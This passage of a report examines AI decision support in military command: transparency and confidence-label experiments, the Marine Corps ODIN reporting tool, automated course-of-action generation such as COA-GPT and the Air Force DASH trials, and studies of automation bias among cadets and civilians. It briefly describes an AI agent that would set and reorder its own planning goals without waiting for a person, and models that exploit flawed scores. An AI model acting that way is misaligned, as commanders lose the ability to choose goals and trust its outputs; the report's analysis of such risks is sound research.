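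People's expectations may affect whether they look for such evidence. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, an earlier experiment with 193 people and a similar task, compared a more reliable adviser with a less reliable one. Tatasciore and colleagues recount that fuller explanations helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable adviser but not from the more reliable one, perhaps because people saw little reason to check the more reliable adviser closely. If this carries over to headquarters, explanations will help officers reject wrong advice least when the software has a good record. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

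One possible remedy is to show the analysis without a recommendation, so that people have to reason for themselves. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 142 students. Students were slightly better at noticing errors in the extra information without a recommendation (94 per cent against 93). But they chose the right vehicle more often with a recommendation (89 per cent against 85), and the extra information improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it. This last finding is tentative because the overall test for a difference between the two conditions was not significant. Still, the experiment gives little support to the idea that removing recommendations improves people's decisions.

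The extra information also slowed correct decisions from 14.2 to 17.8 seconds on average. They took 19.9 seconds with the less detailed version and 15.7 with the more detailed one. The more detailed version used simple symbols to show how the software had reached each score, which may have left students less to work out themselves. Designers who worry about overloading an officer may therefore gain more from improving the layout than from cutting information.

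*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports two experiments on defending a base with uncrewed vehicles. In both, people chose best when the display included reasons, forecasts and uncertainty. The extra information did not slow people down in the first experiment. In the repeat, which moved this information to a separate area below the map, they responded more slowly. The repeat also changed how the display showed uncertainty, so the layout may not be the whole explanation.

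### One reason helped and one number undid it

The same article describes an experiment directly relevant to age stamps. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while software recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason with a time, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour".

When the software gave its reason, people were less complacent and chose better routes, without reporting a higher workload. When it also gave the time the information had arrived, people did about as badly as those who saw no reason, yet they reported more trust in the software than the group that saw only the reason. A hurried reader could misread the time as meaning that the fog would last an hour, or would arrive in an hour. This is a failure of common ground, and "fog seen at 14:10" would probably have avoided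 it.

A reason is most useful when it contains something the person does not already know. In a follow-up study, participants had information about both the old route and the new one, and the explanations did little good. They seemed to hurt people who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

### Where the results hold

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review that reached print in 2024, covers 17 experiments, about half of them military. They found an overall benefit, and workload rose in only two of the experiments. The benefit was clearest when people responded to proposals or supervised a system and could step in. When people merely watched, there was little sign that transparency improved their performance. Looking at a common operating picture is mostly watching, so a headquarters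 should not assume that the better results apply to it.

Twelve of the 17 experiments used people with no expertise in the task, often students. Skraaning and Jamieson were among the exceptions, testing licensed nuclear operators in a simulated control room. Operators responded faster and found the work easier when the display showed the automation's activity beside each piece of equipment. They noticed fewer deviations and checked less when separate screens showed the activities of an agent running the whole plant. These results fit the idea that explanations work best beside the thing they explain, though the agent's task was also harder to follow.

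Another reason to be careful with the student experiments is that participants in the vehicle tasks learned after every mission whether the advice had been right. A watch officer who lets an unknown vessel pass may never find out what it was. Learning when to trust software is therefore likely to take much longer in a headquarters than in a laboratory, even for someone with more expertise.

### Showing how sure the system is

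Tatasciore and colleagues also tested whether showing the adviser's confidence helps. About half of their students saw each recommendation labelled "somewhat" or "highly" confident, and learned in training that these meant 60 and 90 per cent. The labels were perfectly calibrated. In each block of 100 missions, the adviser was right in 30 of the 50 with the lower label and 45 of the 50 with the higher one.

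Students paid attention to the confidence labels. They accepted 91 per cent of the right advice when it had the higher label, compared with 87 per cent when it had the lower one, but they rejected only 64 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 74. The fall in rejections did less harm than it might seem from these percentages, because wrong advice had the higher label only five times in 100 missions. Students followed about two of those five recommendations and about five of the 20 wrong ones with the lower label.

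Overall the labels made no significant difference. On the reported averages, students chose correctly in about 85 per cent of missions with the labels and 84 per cent without them. On the high-confidence missions they were right about 88 per cent of the time, and would have reached 90 per cent by always following the adviser. A warning that advice is doubtful can make people fall back on their own judgment, but it does not improve that judgment. On the low-confidence missions students were right about 82 per cent of the time, close to their result in training without an adviser.

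Results elsewhere are mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots handling ice on their aircraft were less prone to automation bias when they saw up-to-date confidence information. But many adopted a rule of rejecting all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right. Graded alarms, which add a middle category such as "potentially too high", have also helped people judge when to act. In simpler tasks, where people judged whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, ratings, odds and percentages made no difference. Work by Helldin and colleagues is closer to the operating picture. When people could see how uncertain the sensors were, they classified more targets correctly, but they took longer and their workload rose.

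These studies suggest that confidence information helps when a person has another way to check and time to use it. An officer who can send a drone to look at a doubtful contact gains more from a 60 per cent confidence label than one who can only accept or reject the identification.

Some military research simulates this exchange instead of testing it on people. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) models an operator and an AI system that share explanations and confidence levels while planning a strike. Trust grew at first, then collapsed faster than the oversight process could reduce the system's authority. The researchers chose the equations and starting values that produced this result, so it is a useful warning about what could happen, but not evidence of how officers behave.

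### Why fluent text hides doubt

People who are unsure usually show it by pausing, starting again, or raising their voice at the end of a phrase as if asking a question. Clark and Brennan call this rising tone a "try marker" and give the example of a speaker who was not sure a description would pick out the right picture. A commander who hears a young officer say "the minelayer?" knows to ask more.

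A language model writes equally fluent sentences whether the evidence is strong or weak. It predicts likely words, and a sentence about a ship is likely to state what the ship is without expressing doubt. The model can write "probably" or "possibly", but readers can't assume those words match how often it is right unless someone has checked. Readers may also disagree about what the words mean, so Tatasciore and colleagues taught their students a percentage for each label. Testers could check a model's wording as they would a score, by collecting several hundred statements that contain "probably" and counting how many were true.

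Text also has no equivalent of an empty space to show where data is missing. Suppose a drone has filmed six of the ten kilometres of road ahead of a convoy and found nothing. A map can shade the other four kilometres grey, and a table can leave four cells empty. A text summary might read "No enemy activity was observed along the route." The sentence is true, but a reader will take it to cover the whole road. The only hint that it doesn't is the word "observed", which military reports use so often that few people notice it.

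Numbers can also mislead, as the badly calibrated program showed, but readers can question them and testers can check them. The same is true of a well-written summary that includes the figures. "The drone filmed 6 of 10 km and found no vehicles" is shorter than many summaries and makes clear that 4 km went unfilmed. Software can add the coverage figure directly from the drone's records, so that the language model cannot omit it.

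### The Marine Corps reporting tool

Marine Corps units must now use a Maven app, the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN), for situation reports. Units used to write the reports as narrative text, and each level of headquarters combined the reports from below by hand. Under the change, which the Marine Corps announced in June 2026, marines enter structured data, and AI combines figures on personnel, equipment and supplies into a dashboard for commanders, according to U.S. Marine Corps (2026). The order, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026), set the switch for 7 July.

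ODIN mostly replaces prose with data fields, which reduces the risk of fluent but unfounded sentences. A missing figure can also appear as a blank, whereas a written summary gives no sign that it has left out a unit. Neither document describes ODIN as a language model that writes reports. Marines have GenAI.mil for generating text, which Semper Admin Portal's *Enterprise AI, Data, and Software Platforms* lists separately from Maven.

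The fields can leave out the remark that explains a figure. Suppose three companies in a battalion have 24 trucks each, of which 20, 22 and 24 work. The dashboard shows that 66 of 72 trucks, or 92 per cent, are ready. In a narrative report, the first company's commander might have added that its four broken trucks were the only ones in the battalion that carry fuel. If ODIN has no field for this, the battalion will appear ready to move even though it can't refuel.

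The old process could lose that remark too, since every headquarters that rewrote the report could cut it. A dashboard that lets a commander open each company's original entry would be an improvement if the entry has room for a comment. The plan to fill in some fields automatically from what the Marine Corps calls authoritative databases is harder to judge. This saves marines a great deal of typing, but they lose the chance to catch errors they happen to notice while retyping. The Marine Corps also intends ODIN to be its "single source of truth" for operational data, which could discourage a headquarters from keeping any other record to compare it with.

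Some reports will still include narrative. Terrill (2026) wrote in *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* that ODIN would also replace the manual process for after-action reviews, in which units explain what went well or badly. The order keeps these reviews separate, and active units still have 30 days after an operation or major exercise to submit them. Reviews submitted on that schedule are useful for learning lessons but too late for a commander who needs to know about the fuel trucks tonight.

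## How machines generate and rank courses of action

Once a commander knows where the enemy is and which units can move, someone has to work out what those units could do. Software can now draft these options as well as describe the situation. An officer can check a ship's track by sending an aircraft to look, but no one can check a plan this way before it is carried out. Staff judge a plan on whether it is possible and better than the other plans in front of them, so their judgment depends heavily on which alternatives they have.

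### From an order to a ranked list

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides planning into four steps and proposes AI methods for each. South Korean defence and university researchers designed the system but have not yet tested it as a whole.

1. **Mission analysis.** A language model extracts the task, its purpose and its limits from the order that higher headquarters sent. It also has to infer tasks that the order leaves out, such as securing the road to a hill that the unit must take.
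2. **Development.** Software combines the mission with data on terrain, friendly forces and the enemy's likely positions, and generates candidate plans.
3. **Analysis.** A simulated battle tests each plan against the enemy's most likely course of action.
4. **Selection.** Software compares the plans by chance of success, expected losses and reliability, and recommends one.

The third step can favour fragile plans if it simulates only the most likely enemy action. Suppose the enemy has a 60 per cent chance of attacking from the north and a 40 per cent chance of attacking from the south. One plan has a 90 per cent chance of success against the northern attack but only 20 per cent against the southern one, or 62 per cent overall. Another has a 75 per cent chance against either. A simulation of the northern attack alone would rank the first plan higher, although the second is more likely to succeed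 overall.

Park and colleagues' map uses solid lines for enemy units that sensors have found and dashed lines for those that software has inferred. This is a good way to mark guesswork, but a simulation needs a definite position for every unit, so the distinction can disappear when the simulated battle starts.

A feasibility check is different from a score. In the minelayer example, suppose the commander wants to keep the strait open without starting a war, and the software considers four plans. A helicopter boarding party would run out of fuel, so the feasibility check removes that plan. The other three are possible, and the software gives each a mark out of 100 for keeping mines out of the strait and another for avoiding escalation. The totals depend on how much weight each aim gets:

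| Plan | Mines | Escalation | Equal weights | 80% on mines | 70% on escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board from a patrol boat | 70 | 80 | **75** | 72 | 77 |
| Sink with a missile | 95 | 20 | 57.5 | **80** | 42.5 |
| Hold the task group back and shadow the ship | 50 | 95 | 72.5 | 59 | **81.5** |

Each plan ranks first under one of the weightings, although the individual scores never change. The commander's intent includes both aims but no numerical weights, so whoever sets the weights, who may be a programmer who has never met the commander, makes part of the decision. Two staffs using different weights could also arrive at conflicting plans from the same operating picture.

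### Search and simulation

Optimisation methods search for the arrangement of forces with the best score. Even a small case has far too many possible courses of action to generate them all, although Park and colleagues write that current AI can do so with the right data. Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, marked 14 areas on a Swedish peninsula where fighting could take place. A battalion can distribute 16 different platoons among them in 14¹⁶ ways, or about 2.2 billion billion.

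One program for placing platoons starts with 256 placements spread over the whole range of possibilities. It picks one, favouring those with better results, and moves one platoon, preferably to a nearby position. Alternatively, it combines two placements by taking each platoon's position from one or the other. It then simulates the new placement, adds it to the 256 and discards the worst. With ten platoons, the program evaluates about 4,500 of roughly 289 billion possible placements. It cannot guarantee finding the best one, but a staff without the program would compare only a handful.

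The search depends on the simulation that scores each placement. In this simulation, platoons drive between areas, and tables from a US Army school determine the losses when opposing platoons meet. It ignores terrain and weather, and the enemy keeps to fixed routes however the battle goes. A placement can therefore score well because the simulated enemy keeps driving into an ambush that a real one would avoid.

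Park and colleagues propose replacing hand-written rules with a model trained on doctrine, past battles and plans that experts had judged best. Such a model could take in more factors, but staff could no longer read the rule behind a result. It might also favour the tactics of old wars. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, the consultant David Ware similarly warns that training targeting models on historical information biases them towards it.

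### COA-GPT

A language model can draft a plan without a search. An early example is COA-GPT, from the US Army Research Laboratory (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024). It gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo the mission, short extracts from doctrine, a description of the terrain, and a list of every unit with its position. The model returned a named plan with one command for each friendly unit. A person could then ask for changes in ordinary language and get a new plan within seconds.

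The prompt included four standard tests of a plan. The plan has to be feasible with the time and resources available, acceptable in cost and risk, suitable for the mission, and distinguishable from the other plans. But the model only had to explain why its plan passed. A language model can write a convincing explanation for a plan that fails, so this is a much weaker check than having a separate program calculate fuel and distance.

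Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT's plans in a modified version of StarCraft II, a computer strategy game. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and take an objective. Each version of COA-GPT produced five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times. Given only text and no human help, COA-GPT scored higher on average than earlier programs that had trained on the scenario, one of them in 112,000 simulated battles. After human feedback, the best version came within 3.4 per cent of an expert player's average score.

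Each side had an advantage in the comparison. The expert could redirect units throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave each unit a single command at the start. But the human feedback consisted of two fixed instructions from the researchers, including which enemy units to attack, so part of the improvement was due to the researchers.

COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods, possibly because it could not adjust its commands. The scoring penalized those losses less than most commanders would. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost. A unit that crossed a bridge and was then destroyed therefore left the score unchanged, and if it destroyed one enemy unit first, the plan gained 10 points overall.

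*WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for military language models, warns that optimising for enemy casualties or captured territory risks repeating past mistakes of attrition warfare. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, discusses COA-GPT and warns against relying too much on numbers. He recalls the failures of Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary during much of the Vietnam War. GPT-4 Turbo is now far behind the best models, so the 3.4 per cent gap is mainly of historical interest. But a better model does not correct a badly chosen score, and may be better at exploiting its flaws.

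### The Air Force trials of 2025

Much of the public evidence on how such tools compare with military staff comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes the trials. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control post, first work through a scenario with their usual tools while programmers watch. The programmers then have two weeks to write software for one part of the job, and they test it with the battle managers in further runs. The news site Breaking Defense reported that in the first trial, in spring 2025, new tools made decision-making seven times faster and produced three times as many valid solutions.

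The DASH 2 wargame, in July 2025, tested software for matching weapons to targets. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software answered in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, these solutions were matches of weapons to targets rather than battle plans, though a difficult match could also need a second aircraft, an intelligence aircraft and a data link. The software ranked the matches by the commander's intent and often gave reasons.

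Estimates of the speed gain vary widely. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the trials, said the software was sixteen times faster. Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that people took about 16 minutes to produce three options, while the software took about eight seconds to produce ten. By those figures, the software was about 120 times faster overall, or 400 times faster per option. The two officers may have been timing different parts of the work.

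Some of the software's options would not have worked, and Claude said the errors were subtle. His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was an infrared-guided weapon proposed for use in cloudy weather. This probably happened because the Air Force had not given the programs any weather data, an omission that an officer at DASH said had led to wrong answers. A person would consider the weather without being prompted, but software can check feasibility only against the data it has.

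Officials said the software was about as accurate as people, and that one correction to one vendor's program would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to over 90. This is compatible with Claude's account because people also make errors, which the next trial counted.

DASH 3, held in September 2025, required complete courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and risk. American, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool reached 97 per cent, according to the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026).

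The human participants were at a disadvantage. As Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, the organisers deliberately set problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One problem was to protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Participants also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual weapons data and networks. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of new material, but people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The trial is good evidence that software copes better with a mass of unfamiliar data, which is a realistic problem in war, but weak evidence about experienced planners working on problems they know.

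The best tool also relied on a lot of preparation by its developers, who had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative text so that the program could use them. A headquarters would need to repeat at least some of that work whenever its data changed.

The comparison is also uneven because it sets the best tool's 97 per cent against the typical human result of 48 per cent. Suppose seven tools would each get 90 per cent of plans right in the long run, and each drafts 30 plans. There is about a 76 per cent chance that at least one tool would score 97 per cent by getting 29 or more right. Luck on that scale can't explain the gap between 48 and 97, but an Air Force that bought the top-scoring tool should expect it to do somewhat worse next time.

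Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan. If software did each step correctly 97 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent and went uncaught, only about 67 per cent of plans would have no errors. Ohlund said that his team had seen no hallucinations, meaning invented facts, but that none of the tools was ready for operational use. The simulation still did not fully include weather, and people added its effects by hand, for instance by closing an airfield. DASH 3 therefore does not show that the tools had overcome the weakness that Claude described.

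### Trials in 2026

The Air Force has since run harder tests. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes a May 2026 trial that connected tools from different teams. One identified objects, the next matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and a third generated courses of action. An officer estimated that the crew could finish five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour it had previously needed for one. Analysis of the results was still under way, so this is one user's impression. Connecting the tools also means that an error in one can affect the next. If the first tool labels a trawler as a minelayer, the other two may work correctly and still produce a plan to sink it.

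The next DASH took place in July 2026, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that the scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement and ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to a commander's real work but harder to grade, because competent officers can disagree about which plans are valid. Henley gives no accuracy figures, so the results cannot yet be compared with the 97 per cent from DASH 3.

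### Three hundred options for each problem

DASH 2 produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, an average of 300 per problem. One person reviewing all 6,000 within the hour would have 0.6 seconds for each, which is not enough time to read it. At 30 seconds each, the review would take 50 hours.

If 97 per cent of the 300 options were valid, about 9 would be unsound, compared with about 90 if 70 per cent were valid. The 97 per cent rate comes from a different trial with a different task, so these figures give only a rough range. Even nine unsound options are a problem for a reviewer who doesn't know which ones they are.

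An officer who has three minutes for each problem and spends 30 seconds on each option can review six of the 300 options. The software's ranking determines which six, so the officer makes the final choice after the software has effectively ruled out the other 294.

The top options on a ranked list can be much worse than a random draw from it, because many planning errors leave out a cost or a limit and so make a plan look better than it is. A program without weather data, for example, might rank a cheap infrared-guided weapon above a more expensive one that works through cloud. If nine of the 300 options were unsound, six drawn at random would have an 83 per cent chance of all being sound. In the worst case, the nine unsound options would take the first nine places, and the top six would all be unsound. Trials should therefore report how often the top recommendations are valid, as well as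 the rate for all recommendations.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversaw the Air Force's battle-management programmes, argued at a conference covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine that narrow uses of AI let people keep a fairly good idea of what the results should look like. That helps an officer notice a bad option on the list more than it helps them notice that a good one is missing.

### What the list leaves out

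In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that AI can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there is a choice to make. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which people can still see the alternatives, because here the alternatives never reach the screen. Teaching officers to be sceptical does little good if they have nothing else to choose from. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to specify when software must show rival explanations, other targets or its uncertainty, even if this takes longer.

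The argument is stronger than the evidence for it. Talbert mentions the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 but acknowledges that they don't fit, because the crews could see the contrary signs. A better example comes from an exercise in which Talbert's team used AI to monitor hotel cameras. The software gave a low priority to video of a role-player leaving by a side exit with head lowered and in a simple disguise. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognised the person's walk. The team could recover what the ranking had hidden because someone had kept the recording and another sensor gave the analyst a reason to look.

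AI agents could narrow the choice even earlier, by selecting which goals to plan for. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) imagines an agent ordered to maintain air superiority over a sector. It would divide that goal into smaller ones and reorder them as events unfolded, without waiting for a person. The commander might then receive good plans for a goal that nobody in the headquarters had chosen. Davidovic concludes that some such agents cannot be justified in lethal operations for the foreseeable future. The scenarios are largely hypothetical, but the concern applies to any software that sets its own planning goals.

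Human staffs also narrow the choice, probably by more than software does. In DASH 2, people offered three options where the software offered ten. One trial is thin evidence about staffs in general, but few headquarters have time to draft more than a handful of plans. Ohlund considers it part of any good staff officer's job to prepare information and package options for a general. Software can also suggest things a staff would have missed. One sergeant at DASH 2 said that when a task needed sensors, a particular reconnaissance aircraft came to mind automatically, although a space system might do the job without risking the aircraft.

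This reply is convincing about the number of options but less so about their variety. Staff officers are supposed to make their three options different so that the commander has a real choice, but the three highest-scoring options in a software-generated list of 300 may use the same aircraft and weapon, with takeoffs five minutes apart. A staff officer can also tell the commander which options they rejected and why. Software can do this reliably only if it keeps a log.

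Schubert and colleagues address the lack of variety by grouping placements that are similar and lead to similar results, so that the commander sees several kinds of plan instead of several versions of one. The designers still have to decide what counts as similar, and two plans with similar positions and losses could be grouped together even if only one involved fighting in a town. Software could also show which plan ranks first under different weights. For the minelayer, this would put the boarding, the missile and the shadowing side by side, and the commander would have to decide how much risk of war to accept.

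## When people trust the machine too much or too little

An officer who receives a ranked list of plans, a hostile label or an alert still has to decide whether to accept it. Officers can agree too readily, which is the main public worry, or resist too stubbornly. A headquarters that trains them out of one habit may push them into the other.

### Following, rejecting and losing the thread

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. A watch officer makes an error of commission if a patrol boat has just reported that a contact is a trawler, but the officer treats it as a minelayer because the display labels it as one. The officer makes an error of omission if the software fails to flag a speedboat and the officer never checks the radar. Omissions are harder to study because nothing visible happens when they occur.

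An article for West Point's Modern War Institute by Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews made the mistake the cues suggested more often than crews with paper checklists did. They also talked less among themselves before deciding. In a headquarters, the reduced discussion may be more harmful, because a colleague's question is one of the few things that can stop an error caused by too much or too little trust in the machine.

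Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which a person rejects a machine's advice when it is right. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives a good example of why this matters. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, even though they are still responsible for the aircraft. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can, and corrections by hand make a crash more likely.

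People who only monitor a system take in information more passively and notice its failures later. When they have to step in, they first need time to work out what is going on. Richard and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier experiments) by Linda Onnasch and others, in which more automation improved routine performance and often reduced workload, but left people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation failed. In studies of people supervising remote or multiple vehicles, the time available to intervene often predicted success better than experience did.

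Better software can make over-reliance worse. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

### When a second opinion helps

How much a person's judgment adds depends on how often the machine is right. Take a choice with two possible answers, such as friendly or hostile, and consider only the cases in which the officer and the machine disagree. One of them must be right. Let p be the chance that it is the machine, f₁ the share of right advice that the officer follows, and f₀ the share of wrong advice that the officer follows. The final answer is correct when the officer follows right advice or rejects wrong advice:

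accuracy = p × f₁ + (1 − p) × (1 − f₀)

Suppose an officer follows 60 per cent of the machine's right advice and 20 per cent of its wrong advice, and so can tell the two apart to some extent. If the machine is right in 80 per cent of disagreements, the officer's final answer is correct 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for always following the machine. If the machine is right in only 40 per cent of disagreements, the same officer is correct 72 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for always following it.

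| Machine right, when they disagree | Never follow | Use judgment | Always follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | **80%** | 76% | 20% |
| 40% | 60% | **72%** | 40% |
| 60% | 40% | **68%** | 60% |
| 80% | 20% | 64% | **80%** |

This officer's judgment is more accurate than both fixed rules only if the machine is right in 25 to about 67 per cent of disagreements. Above that range, the officer's review lowers accuracy, even though the officer rejects most of the wrong advice.

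The p in the formula is the chance that the program is right when it and the officer disagree, not the accuracy that a supplier would advertise. Suppose a program is right 90 per cent of the time and an officer 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases they disagree 26 times, and the program is right in 18 of those, or 69 per cent. If the officer is also right 90 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 50 per cent. It can therefore make sense for a novice to defer to a program that an expert should question.

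A program's good record does not by itself mean that officers should always obey it. The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but firing on a friendly aircraft may be far worse than holding fire on a hostile one, or the reverse. Also, p can change without warning, for example when an enemy starts using decoys. A headquarters may sensibly accept somewhat lower accuracy on ordinary days so that someone is still in the habit of checking when the software goes wrong.

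### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Experiments can estimate how often people follow right and wrong advice, though hardly any have used military participants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say that *What is Human in Judgment?* provides the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

In May 2025, researchers invited 529 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to take a survey, and 236 completed it. The cadets had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet classified ten aircraft with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, the cadet then saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change the answer. The survey described the algorithm or analyst as either extensively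 tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

For comparison they used 702 civilians from an identical survey in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

The main results cover the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, because a careful person could see enough in those rounds to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent) for civilians. By the researchers' count, both groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4 per cent of trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians.

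The cadets also changed their answers more often when their adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases across all rounds with advice, against 4.6 per cent when it hadn't). It made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm. Civilians hardly responded to the testing record (11.7 per cent against 11.4). Asking about testing is a good habit, although in this experiment the record was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

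### What the percentages are percentages of

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. These rates come from a regression that uses only trials with wrong advice. They are roughly double the rates across all 516 cadet trials and 1,592 civilian trials in the same experiment, because about half of those trials contained right advice. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians, don't overlap, but the cadets' rate is based on about twenty errors.

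Even the higher rates understate how persuasive wrong advice is, because they include people who had already made the same mistake and so couldn't switch to it. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and civilians 52 per cent. If their first answers in the main rounds were about as accurate, wrong advice overturned about one in nine of the cadets' right answers and one in three of the civilians'. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit and showed the whole aircraft.

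The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. If about half of the cadets' 516 trials contained right advice, 229 rejections would mean they turned down nearly nine-tenths of it. But people who were right 77 per cent of the time in practice would usually have agreed with right advice from the start. The count therefore seems to include many trials in which cadets kept their answer because it already matched the algorithm's. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. The 45 per cent figure is poor evidence that people reject right advice nearly half the time, or that the two groups are equally averse.

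Rejecting the algorithm may also have been sensible. Advice that is right half the time on a two-way question is no better than a coin toss. If a cadet is right 77 per cent of the time, such an adviser is right in only 23 per cent of their disagreements, so the cadet does best to ignore it. The survey gave cadets no accuracy figure from which to work this out.

### Is it the training?

Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training in decision-making and AI may explain the cadets' lower error rate, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, with about 14 per cent answering both questions in a short quiz correctly, compared with 0.28 per cent of the full civilian survey. They were also more enthusiastic than the comparison group about AI's benefits, more worried about its dangers, and much less likely to think it was more accurate than people.

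But in the regression, neither a person's background in AI nor their practice score significantly predicted whether they followed wrong advice, while being a cadet did. Training may not be the reason, because West Point also selects its students, and cadets may have tried harder at a task that resembles their future job. The result is encouraging for military educators, but it doesn't show which course they should copy.

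The experiment also differs from work in a headquarters, because cadets in their early twenties are not commanders and comparing the outline of an aircraft with a guide is much simpler than judging a course of action. Chatbots became common in the three years between the two surveys, which may have changed civilians' willingness to trust an algorithm even though, as the researchers point out, the identification task does not depend on technical knowledge. And because participants always answered before they saw any advice, the experiment could not measure errors of omission.

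### Nine countries and few soldiers

The civilians came from a larger study by Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). It surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia, with only city-dwellers in the last two. Its main finding is that reliance on AI changes unevenly as knowledge increases. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, and levelled off among those who knew the most. The pattern resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they understand.

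If the same pattern holds in armed forces, a short introductory course could make matters worse by moving people from suspicion to misplaced confidence. The study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone, so this possibility still needs testing.

Military studies have mostly measured attitudes. In 2025, Paul Lushenko published a conjoint experiment conducted in the US military, in which participants judged descriptions that differed in several features at once so that he could work out which features drove their choices. Together with an earlier study of cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, it suggests that people in the military trust AI in theory but hold what Kahn and colleagues quote as a "conservative understanding" of its proper use and oversight. This is somewhat reassuring, but attitudes may not predict behaviour. An officer who favours strict oversight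 in a questionnaire may still approve a target without opening the file after reviewing dozens of others that night.

*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) gives an idea of how thin the military evidence is. It reviews 54 experiments on human-AI teams and puts only seven in a combined category for aviation, the military and space. Three of the seven are plainly military. Two of these involve reconnaissance photography, and in the third, players hunted targets in the video game Arma III. The others include a moon-landing game, spacecraft maintenance and an airliner emergency. In 34 of the 54 experiments, the team was one person and one AI, whereas a headquarters has dozens of people and several programs. The review misses some relevant work because it covers only papers that use the phrase "human-AI team", but a broader search would have to find much more military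 evidence to change this impression.

Two well-documented military disasters help fill the gap. They can't be used to estimate rates, but they involved trained crews who believed they were about to die.

### Patriot in 2003

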